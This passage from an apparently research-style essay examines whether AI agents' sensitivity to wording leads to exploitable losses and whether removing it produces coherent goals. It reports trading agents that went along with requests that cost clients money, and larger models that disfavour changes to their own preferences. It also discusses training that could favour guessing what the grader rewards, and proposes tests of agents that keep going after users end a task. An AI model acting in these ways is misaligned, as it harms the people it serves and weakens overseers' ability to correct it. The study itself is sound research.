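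A different restatement hurt a stronger model's bidding far more. Zhu and colleagues also tested GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which bid almost exactly their true values under the standard rules. They then described the same payment rule as a "price to win" set by the highest bid from anyone else. The average error rose from zero to $8.70 for Claude Sonnet 5 and from $0.12 to $2.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, while the two GPT-5 models didn't change. In many of its plans, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly derived the best bid for a different auction, in which winners pay their own bids. With three bidders, that bid is two-thirds of one's value. Bidding two-thirds of one's value in a second-price auction against truthful rivals gives up about 26% of the expected profit.

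This is the clearest case here of an equivalent description leading a recent model into a substantial loss. The model misunderstood the rule, so teaching it to treat gains and losses alike would not fix the error.

### Losses for other people

An agent may also harm the people it works for without losing anything itself. In *A Push Down the Mountain* (2026), a simulated counterparty, UBS, repeatedly asked a trading agent to trade in a particular direction. The trades could trigger clients' stop-loss orders, which automatically close a position once the price reaches a set level. There were 60 requests for each wording, over ten runs.

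| Wording of the request | Agent went along | Simulated client losses |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 5% | $0.76 million |
| Gain | 10% | $1.21 million |
| Credit | 18% | $1.27 million |
| Loss | 25% | $1.77 million |
| Blame | 33% | $2.81 million |

Blame and credit wording brings in how others might judge the agent, so comparing gain with loss wording is closer to a test of description invariance. Agents made 6 trades under gain wording and 15 under loss wording, in only ten runs each. Most of the trades came at two of the six requests in each run. Agents accepted the first of these 75% of the time under loss or blame wording and 45% under gain or credit wording. For the second, the rates were 80% and 40%. The wording seems to have mattered mainly where the agent was already inclined to agree.

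### Bets at a model's own odds

Several researchers have calculated how much a bettor could win from a model's stated probabilities. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models about the next day's stock returns. In one example, a model gave a 40% chance to one range of returns, 38.33% to the next range and 81.67% to the two combined. A bettor who buys a bet on each of the two ranges and sells a bet on the combined range, with a third of the total stake on each bet, is guaranteed a profit of about 1.1 cents per dollar staked. Average guaranteed profits ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2.

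Most of these inconsistencies involve adding probabilities together, as in Ramsey-style bets on a die, rather than describing one option in two ways. But an irrelevant remark in the prompt, that the user's phone battery was at 70%, also made GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts less coherent, and some such remarks increased the guaranteed profit about tenfold. The model gave identical answers in all five runs 95% of the time, so random variation wasn't the main cause. Asking about all 14 events in one prompt almost eliminated the profit.

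*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested description invariance directly by asking models for the probability of the same event under different descriptions. It also tested two other rules of probability, with ten scenarios for each rule. When models answered in separate conversations, more than half the scenarios allowed a Dutch book for almost every combination of model and rule. When they answered within one conversation, the overall rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. Seeing its earlier answers was apparently enough for a model to keep the later ones consistent.

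Even a one-point difference between two answers allows a Dutch book, so these rates don't show how much an agent could lose. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) gives a limit for a related case, in which a forecaster's current probabilities differ from the ones it expects to hold after an update. If D is the distance between the two sets of probabilities, a bettor can guarantee taking at most D/(1 + D) of the forecaster's starting wealth. For a yes-or-no question, D is the difference between the two probabilities, so a 20-point difference allows a guaranteed loss of at most a sixth of that wealth.

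### The missing money-pump experiment

All these betting profits are hypothetical. There seems to be no published experiment that repeatedly restates the same options to an AI agent, charges it for each swap and records its losses. *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (2024) looked for cycles in models' preferences between resources and asked the models whether to remove them, but did not measure any money lost. *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* argues that any next-word predictor must have intransitive preferences and so be open to a money pump. The argument is based on how the models work and doesn't establish whether the losses would be large. Andrews and Sarkar also cite a 2025 paper by Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper on repairing Dutch-book and money-pump vulnerabilities in language models.

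The $600 fund from the worked money pump would make a simple test. An agent would start with the gamble and a cash balance, and be told to finish with as much as possible. A scripted trader would offer swaps for $1 each and describe every option completely. The experimenter would compare several conditions.

| Condition | What the result would measure |
|---|---|
| New session for each offer, wording alternates | Losses without memory |
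| New session for each offer, wording stays the same | Losses from random variation alone |
| Agent sees a log of past trades in the trader's words | Whether a record stops the losses |
| Agent sees the same log with each option in a standard form | Whether failure to recognise an option was the problem |

The test needs a condition with constant wording because an agent that chooses partly at random will also pay to swap back and forth. Suppose the agent accepts 81% of swaps into the favoured option and 19% of swaps into the other, a framing gap of 62 points. If the trader always picks the favourable wording, the agent pays about $81 over 100 offers at $1 per swap. With constant wording it still pays about $31, so only $50 of the loss comes from the change of wording. Raising the fee until the agent refuses would then show how strong its conflicting preferences are.

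Filbry and colleagues' results suggest that a log would prevent much of the loss, but keeping two forecasts consistent is easier than refusing a trade that looks attractive now. The test should also include longer contracts, where matching a new offer to an old log entry takes more than subtraction.

Researchers could also look for exploitable patterns in ordinary purchases. Economists use a money pump index for this, and *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (2026) gives an example. At one set of prices, a consumer spends $11 on a first bundle of goods although a second bundle costs $8. At other prices, the consumer spends $9 on the second bundle although the first costs $7. A trader who bought each bundle at its lower price and sold it to the consumer at its higher price would make $5, or 25% of the $20 the consumer spent. Researchers could apply the index to an agent's purchases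 under different product descriptions to estimate its possible loss without exploiting the agent.

### Why people are rarely pumped

People have inconsistent preferences too, yet clear cases of money-pumping are hard to find. The online discussion *Real-world examples of money-pumping?* suggests several reasons. Finding someone's inconsistency takes effort, and each trade may earn the exploiter very little. Victims also become suspicious of odd offers, learn from their losses, or run out of money. One contributor knew someone who repeatedly bought a games console, then sold it cheaply to friends when he couldn't pay the rent, but even this may have been bad budgeting rather than cyclic preferences.

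AI agents weaken some of these protections. Software can make thousands of offers at almost no cost, so a profit of a cent per trade may be worthwhile. An agent that keeps no memory between sessions won't notice a pattern of swaps across them. A seller can also test offers on another copy of the same model first.

But automation also makes the losses easier to detect and limit. A company can cap its agent's spending, block it from buying back what it has just sold, and search its records for repeated trades. Once a developer finds a weakness, one update can fix it in every copy of the agent, whereas each human victim has to learn separately.

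A seller can exploit an agent without a full money pump by using whichever description makes the agent pay most and never buying the goods back. The agent then overpays in many unrelated purchases. This is probably the more likely way for wording to cost AI agents money, and it is harder to detect because the agent never trades its way back to where it started.

### How strong the pressure is

These experiments suggest that exploitation currently puts only weak and uneven pressure on agents to become invariant. The easiest way to influence a shopping agent is to add a claim, such as an endorsement. If users complain that their agents believed false endorsements, developers will teach the agents to check them, but the agents will still be just as sensitive to differences in wording between equivalent descriptions. Large mistakes, such as Claude Sonnet 5's in the auction, give developers a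 reason to improve how models read rules. Small mistakes give them much less reason, because halving an error in the auction example cuts the loss by three-quarters.

Training on text, however, can make a model give the same statement different probabilities in different formats. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) proves that this can happen even if the model predicts its training text perfectly. If claims in one format are true more often than claims in another, the model learns to use the format as evidence. In the paper's example, it assigns the statement a probability of (1 + ρ)/2 in one format and (1 − ρ)/2 in the other. With ρ = 0.2, a trader can use the first format to sell the model a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true for 60 cents, then use the second to buy it back for 40. The trader keeps 20 cents whether or not the statement is true. The format is no longer evidence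 when the trader chooses it, but the prediction task doesn't teach the model this.

Training for accuracy may push agents toward coherence more than exploitation does. In Andrews and Sarkar's study of 15 models, the rankings for coherence and accuracy had a correlation of 0.91, although general capability could explain both. If leading agents lost large sums in a money-pump experiment despite having a record of their trades, that would be a reason to expect much more pressure from exploitation.

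## Does removing framing sensitivity create coherent goals?

Description invariance and goal-directedness are different properties. Goal-directedness is the tendency to bring about the same kind of outcome across many situations, by whatever actions achieve it. An agent can have either property without the other:

| | Pursues an outcome across situations | Pursues nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Responds alike to equivalent descriptions | A chess program that plays to win from any position, whichever notation a user enters it in | A calculator that gives 42 for both "6 × 7" and "six times seven" |
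| Responds differently to them | A doctor who spends decades trying to cure cancer, but favours surgery more after reading survival rates than after reading death rates | A text-completion program that continues a cheerful description cheerfully and a gloomy one gloomily |

An extremely goal-directed agent, one that achieves its aim however anyone describes its situation, must be invariant wherever wording could affect that aim. But an agent can be invariant without being goal-directed. In practice, developers who make an agent less sensitive to wording might also unintentionally make it pursue outcomes more consistently.

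### What expected utility theory leaves open

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018), argued that an agent can be perfectly coherent and pursue nothing that we would recognise as a goal. Imagine a robot that lies on the floor and twitches. Let h be everything that has happened so far and a be an action, and define

U(h, a) = 1 if the robot does a after h, and 0 otherwise.

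We can construct a utility function that an agent maximises with every twitch. We can do the same for any behaviour, so learning that an agent maximises expected utility doesn't tell us that it is goal-directed.

Bales also argues that expected utility theory predicts an AI's behaviour only once we limit which utility functions the AI might have. Suppose an agent pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get the apple back. This looks like a money pump, but we can model the agent as maximising expected utility by giving separate utilities to "a banana at time 1", "a carrot at time 2" and "an apple at time 3". Limiting the possible utility functions makes prediction possible. For example, a system that gains one unit of utility for every chess game won, whenever and wherever it is played, would plausibly have reasons to survive and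 acquire resources. But justifying such a limit requires knowledge of how developers build AI, which the axioms can't provide.

Description invariance is a limit of this kind, since it rules out utilities that depend on wording alone. An observer could no longer excuse the agent in the $600 pump by saying it values "the gamble, described as a loss" separately from the same gamble described as a gain. But the limit is too weak to produce goals. The twitching robot passes because it ignores everything said to it, and so responds to equivalent descriptions alike. The fruit trader also passes, because the time of a trade is a fact about the trade, not its wording.

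Coherence implies goal-directedness only if the agent also cares about outcomes. Training may well make it care, because a developer who rewards an agent for finishing tasks strengthens behaviour that finishes them and weakens behaviour that wastes effort by going in circles. This is a good reason to expect goal-directed agents, but it depends on how the agents are rewarded and applies whether or not they are sensitive to wording.

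### Whether a force towards coherence acts on wording

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepts that coherence is logically compatible with any behaviour, but thinks the more important question is which behaviour coherence makes more likely. She also argues that coherence depends on whether an agent's behaviour fits the preferences and beliefs it actually has, not on whether an observer can invent a utility function to fit that behaviour.

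In her example, an assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and later accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for something no better than the original membership. Perhaps the assistant wanted this sequence of purchases. But if it wants the user to have a good membership and to keep their money, and merely weighs these aims differently in each comparison, it has a reason to change. Its makers have a similar reason to change it, and a more coherent competitor would have an advantage over it.

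Since repairs to incoherent preferences are usually mild and reduce waste, Grace expects the agent to push harder for whatever it already favoured. She doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure towards coherence is. Humans still have incoherent preferences after hundreds of thousands of years of exposure to it.

Another of her examples helps test whether the force acts on sensitivity to wording. A creature that values a red ball at fifteen blue balls on Tuesdays and at ten on other days isn't incoherent, because it can treat Tuesday's red balls as a different good. Nothing inside it pushes it to change. An agent that truly cared how people described its outcomes would be in the same position. Any pressure to change would have to come from its owner. If you refuse to pay $13 for a red ball and your AI then buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday, the two of you have together paid $2 more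 than necessary. A company has the same reason to object if its purchasing agent pays more when a purchase is described as avoiding a loss.

The force acts directly on an agent that cares only about money, like the one in the $600 pump. Whether the repair makes an agent more goal-directed depends on how the agent settles the conflict. Suppose an agent meets two wordings of a decision about a project equally often. It supports the project in 90% of its decisions under one wording and 30% under the other, and opposes it in the rest. Each decision scores +1 for support and −1 for opposition.

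| Repair | Support under the two wordings | Average push |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% and 30% | +0.2 |
| Always act as under the first wording | 90% and 90% | +0.8 |
| Always act as under the second wording | 30% and 30% | −0.4 |
| Meet in the middle | 60% and 60% | +0.2 |

All three repairs make the agent's choice probabilities invariant. Keeping either old disposition makes the agent push harder, in a direction that depends on which one it keeps, while averaging the two leaves its push unchanged. If the agent kept one at random, it would on average push at least as hard as before, because the absolute value of an average is never larger than the average of the absolute values. So Grace is right about the tendency, but a developer who controls the repair can avoid it. The models that changed a third of their advice, mostly to or from "uncertain", could become invariant by always answering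 "uncertain", which would reduce their influence.

### Do preferences become more coherent with scale?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for coherent preferences in 23 language models. They wrote 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and asked each model which of two it would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They then fitted a utility with mean μ and variance σ² to every outcome, so that

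P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the difference between two utilities into a probability.

The utilities fitted larger models better. For the largest models, the probability that preferences among three randomly chosen outcomes formed a cycle fell below 1%. Larger models also valued a lottery at closer to the average value of its prizes. Mazeika and colleagues then asked open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This was the closest the study came to testing goal-directedness, but naming a painting takes only one step and involves no obstacles.

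A model can be coherent in this sense without being description-invariant, because the team asked every question with the options in both orders and pooled the answers before fitting the utilities. Suppose a model picks the parrot every time it comes first and 40% of the time when it comes second. The pooled figure is 70%, which can fit a utility function even though reversing the order changes the probability by 60 points. Strong pooled preferences limit the effect of order, since a pooled figure of 95% requires at least 90% in each order. Larger models had stronger preferences on average, so order probably mattered less to them. Pooling the two orders provides no such evidence about gain and loss wording.

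GPT-4o illustrates the difference. Mazeika and colleagues analysed its utilities in detail, yet Chandramouli and Gernand measured a 41-point framing gap when it had no information cards to read. Its apparent values also depend on how one asks. Its pairwise choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, but it may deny preferring one country's people to another's if a user asks outright. These are different questions, so the contrast doesn't strictly violate invariance, but it is a reason not to read the fitted utilities as settled goals. The answer format is another reason, because a model with no preference between two outcomes still had to pick one, and any consistent way of breaking ties would look like a preference.

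Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models gave lower ratings to futures in which their preferences had reversed, especially their strong preferences. They note that this doesn't mean current models resist having their values changed. But if training a model for consistency also lowered these ratings, developers would find later mistakes harder to correct. The study can't show whether it would, because it compares models that differ in size, data and training, and didn't test what else changes when a model is made less sensitive to wording.

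### The hot mess hypothesis

In 2023, the machine learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed the opposite trend. His "hot mess" hypothesis is that more intelligent entities behave less coherently, and a single goal describes their behaviour less well. He asked one group of people to rank AI models, humans, other creatures and organisations by intelligence, and a separate group to rank them by coherence. The entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. These rankings are opinions, and people may just notice more contradictions in entities with complicated aims.

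Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a team that includes Sohl-Dickstein, measured incoherence in models' mistakes instead. They gave a model the same task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's typical answer lies from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. Error-incoherence is variance divided by error. A score of 0 means the model makes the same mistake every time, and a score of 1 means its mistakes have no consistent direction.

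The team tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. Errors became more incoherent the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took. Task difficulty didn't fully explain this, because even on the same task, errors were clearly more incoherent in long attempts than in short ones, while accuracy was about the same. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more coherent on easy questions, but on the hardest questions incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though that trend was noisy. Giving models a larger reasoning budget and combining several attempts both reduced incoherence.

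Incoherence here is the proportion of error that comes from variance, so a model can be "more incoherent" even though its answers vary less. If a small model has a bias² of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10, and a larger one has 0.05 for both, incoherence doubles from 25% to 50% although the larger model's variance is half as large. A low score also doesn't imply that a model has a goal, since one that always confuses miles with kilometres makes perfectly coherent errors without pursuing anything.

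The experiments also didn't vary the wording of the tasks, only the random draws and, on the knowledge questions, the worked examples in the prompt. A model could therefore score 0 on incoherence and still be highly sensitive to framing. For example, a model might always be right under gain wording and always wrong under loss wording. If the correct choice is coded as 1 and the wrong one as 0, testing only the loss wording gives a bias² of 1 and a variance of 0, so incoherence is 0. Mixing the two wordings equally gives a bias² and a variance of 0.25 each, so incoherence is 50%. Counting wording as a source of variation would make the measure a useful test of invariance for tasks with correct answers.

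The two studies conflict less than one would expect from their titles. Mazeika and colleagues asked for one-letter answers, while the hot mess results are strongest for long reasoning and long series of actions. A model may rank 500 outcomes consistently and still fail to act on that ranking for an hour. If so, making a model's short answers invariant to framing would do little by itself to make the model pursue a goal persistently, which is the behavior that worries safety researchers.

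### Varied training and strategies that generalise

How developers remove framing effects may matter more than the removal itself. An obvious method is to train a model on many wordings of each task and reward it for success. But varied training might also favour strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward, over tricks that work in only a few.

Suppose a developer spreads training evenly over ten wordings of a task. A shortcut that works under only one of them, such as picking whatever the prompt calls "safe", earns a reward in a tenth of the attempts. Working out which option is best earns a reward under all ten, and so does guessing what the grader will reward. Training on many wordings therefore removes the shortcut but could leave the agent with either of the other two strategies. An agent that habitually looks for whatever the grader rewards would be less sensitive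 to wording and more goal-directed, but its goal would be one its developers don't want.

This is the best argument that the two properties will develop together. But ten paraphrases of one task vary much less than ten different tasks, so rewording alone may add little to the effect. A developer can also check the final answers against facts, so a model gains less from guessing what the grader will reward when that differs from the correct answer.

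### Methods that act inside the model

Researchers have also tried to reduce these effects by changing a model's internal state while it reads a prompt. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, built a benchmark of about 24,000 decisions in medical triage, law, moral dilemmas and conflicts between social roles. They rewrote each one to stress a different value, to make consequences seem nearer or more distant, or to make an option more vivid. Their method, VALIGN, has three parts:

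- A system prompt tells the model to step back from the presentation and let its core values guide it.
- The method adds a "value direction" to the model's internal state. The team extracts this direction by asking the model which values it uses when it makes decisions.
- It removes the four directions in which time framing and vividness most change the internal state.

If h is the internal state, w the value direction, α the strength of the push, and v₁ to v₄ the four directions, the second and third parts replace h with

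h′ = h* − Σ (h* · vᵢ)vᵢ, where h* = h + αw.

The table gives the share of decisions that changed after the rewriting.

| Model | No remedy | Instruction to evaluate objectively | VALIGN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.6% | 50.7% | 13.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 21.9% | 52.3% | 18.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.3% | 53.1% | 21.1% |

The middle column is suspicious because two unrelated coin tosses would also differ half the time. The instruction may have made the models' answers more random rather than more sensitive to framing. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, an instruction to ignore the phrasing reduced the changes by a third.

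Not every changed decision in the benchmark violates description invariance either. One rewrite turns a "post with harmful ideology" into "a contested idea raising an open debate". An idea can be contested without being harmful, so a model may have good reason to treat the two differently. Plain paraphrases also changed many decisions. On the scenarios used for value framing, they changed 18% of Llama's decisions, compared with 39.9% when the rewriting stressed a different value.

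The value direction is the part of VALIGN most likely to make a model's preferences more uniform, since it pushes every decision the same way. Removing it barely changed Llama's results for two of the three kinds of framing. Without it, 12.5% of decisions changed under time framing and 13.2% under vividness, compared with 13.3% and 13.4% with the full method. Under value framing, removing it raised the rate from 12.8% to 28.7%. The system prompt still instructed the model to rely on its core values in every case, so the comparison doesn't remove all pressure towards those values, but it suggests that developers can remove some framing effects without pushing a model towards a fixed set of values.

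Greater consistency didn't always mean better decisions. In the role conflicts, VALIGN raised Qwen2.5's accuracy under time framing by 16.5 points, to 71.4%, but cut Mistral's accuracy under value framing by 18.8 points, to 42.1%. Hwang and colleagues measured choices, confidence and accuracy, but not whether the models pursued any outcome more persistently afterwards.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, used a simpler intervention on Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. They wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they encouraged or discouraged a mental shortcut. They averaged the difference in the model's internal states across these pairs to get a bias direction, then subtracted it while the model answered. This reduced the models' bias scores by 26% to 32%. Their tests included the order of options, which changed 56% of Llama's choices and 66% of Qwen's before the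 intervention. They did not test gain and loss wording.

Subtracting the learned directions reduced bias by only 1.6% more than subtracting a random one, so much of the improvement may come from disturbing the model rather than from removing a specific bias. Huang and colleagues also tested general ability on 25 benchmarks. Llama lost less than one point on average, but Qwen lost 19 points under the setting that best reduced errors of judgement. An agent that becomes steadier because it takes in less of what it reads has become more like the twitching robot than a determined planner. The benchmarks covered reasoning, knowledge, medicine, safety and writing quality, and none was designed to detect new goals.

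Consistency training changes the model's weights instead. The trainer shows the model two versions of a prompt and penalises any difference between its answers, for instance by (p − p′)², where p and p′ are the probabilities of the same choice under each version. Any model with p = p′ incurs no penalty, including one that always tosses a coin, so the penalty doesn't favour any particular preference. If training could adjust the two probabilities separately, each small step would move them towards each other by equal amounts. An agent at 90% and 30% would end at 60%, leaving its average probability of making that choice unchanged. In a real network, both probabilities depend on the same weights, so they may converge on a different value. If the trainer instead used the model's answer to one version as the target for both, training would lock in whatever disposition that version happened to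 bring out.

### Invariant facts and uniform preferences

Wording can affect an agent's valuation in two ways. It can change which option the agent thinks a description refers to, or it can change how much the agent values an option that it has identified correctly. Write ô(d) for the agent's reading of description d. Then

v(d) = u(ô(d), d).

Training on facts makes the first input to u, the reading, the same for equivalent descriptions, so that ô(d) = ô(d′). Making preferences uniform removes the second input, the description itself, so that u depends on d only through the reading.

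Developers can train a model to recognise equivalent descriptions without training it to have uniform preferences, because whether two descriptions are equivalent is a factual question with a correct answer. An AI adviser to a health ministry can learn that "200 saved" and "400 die" describe the same programme, and report both figures whichever wording it receives. Its trainers can mark these reports without deciding which programme is better, and the adviser can then apply the ministry's aims or leave the choice to the minister. Canonicalisation does something similar from outside the model. Training for uniform preferences, by contrast, makes the model settle on one answer in the disease problem and in thousands of other dilemmas. Those answers could amount to a ranking of outcomes that no developer has examined.

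More coherent goals and greater competence may be hard to separate in practice. A model that gets better at recognising equivalent options may notice its own conflicting choices and resolve them, as Grace's argument predicts. It will also be better at achieving any goals it already has, because it will misread fewer instructions and contracts.

An experiment could find out. It would start with several copies of one model and give each the same amount of extra training.

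| Copy | Extra training | Expected result if facts and preferences are separable |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Unrelated text | No change |
| Facts | Report the same correct facts under every wording | Fewer misreadings, no new persistence |
| Preferences | Choose the same option under every wording | Smaller framing gap, perhaps more persistence |
| Reward | Finish varied tasks under many wordings | Smaller framing gap, more persistence if varied training favours reward-seeking |

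Before and after training, the experimenter would measure each copy's framing gap on new topics, using complete descriptions. A second set of tests would measure goal pursuit by giving each copy a task of several steps in which the usual route to the outcome fails partway through. The experimenter would record whether the copy found another route, whether it gave something up to do so, and whether it kept going after the user had ended the task. The experimenter should also check whether the copy favoured the same outcome in unrelated tasks where nobody had asked for it.

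These goal tests must keep their wording fixed. If the wording varied, an agent that had merely stopped changing its mind would look more persistent, even if it pushed no harder than before under any single wording. Suppose the agent that supported a project 90% of the time under one wording and 30% under the other settles at 60%. It will seem steadier in a test that mixes the wordings, but less committed than before in a test that uses only the first. A rise in persistence under constant wording would be much better evidence that training had strengthened a goal.

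The experimenter would also have to rule out the possibility that some copies persist more because they understand the task description better. Giving every copy the same standard-form description would remove most of that advantage, so any remaining difference in persistence would more probably come from what the copies pursue. The experimenter would need about 290 independent tasks per copy to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference if the share of tasks continued against instructions rose from 20% to 30%. The experiment would also need several training runs of each kind, because two copies trained the same way could resolve the same conflict in opposite ways.
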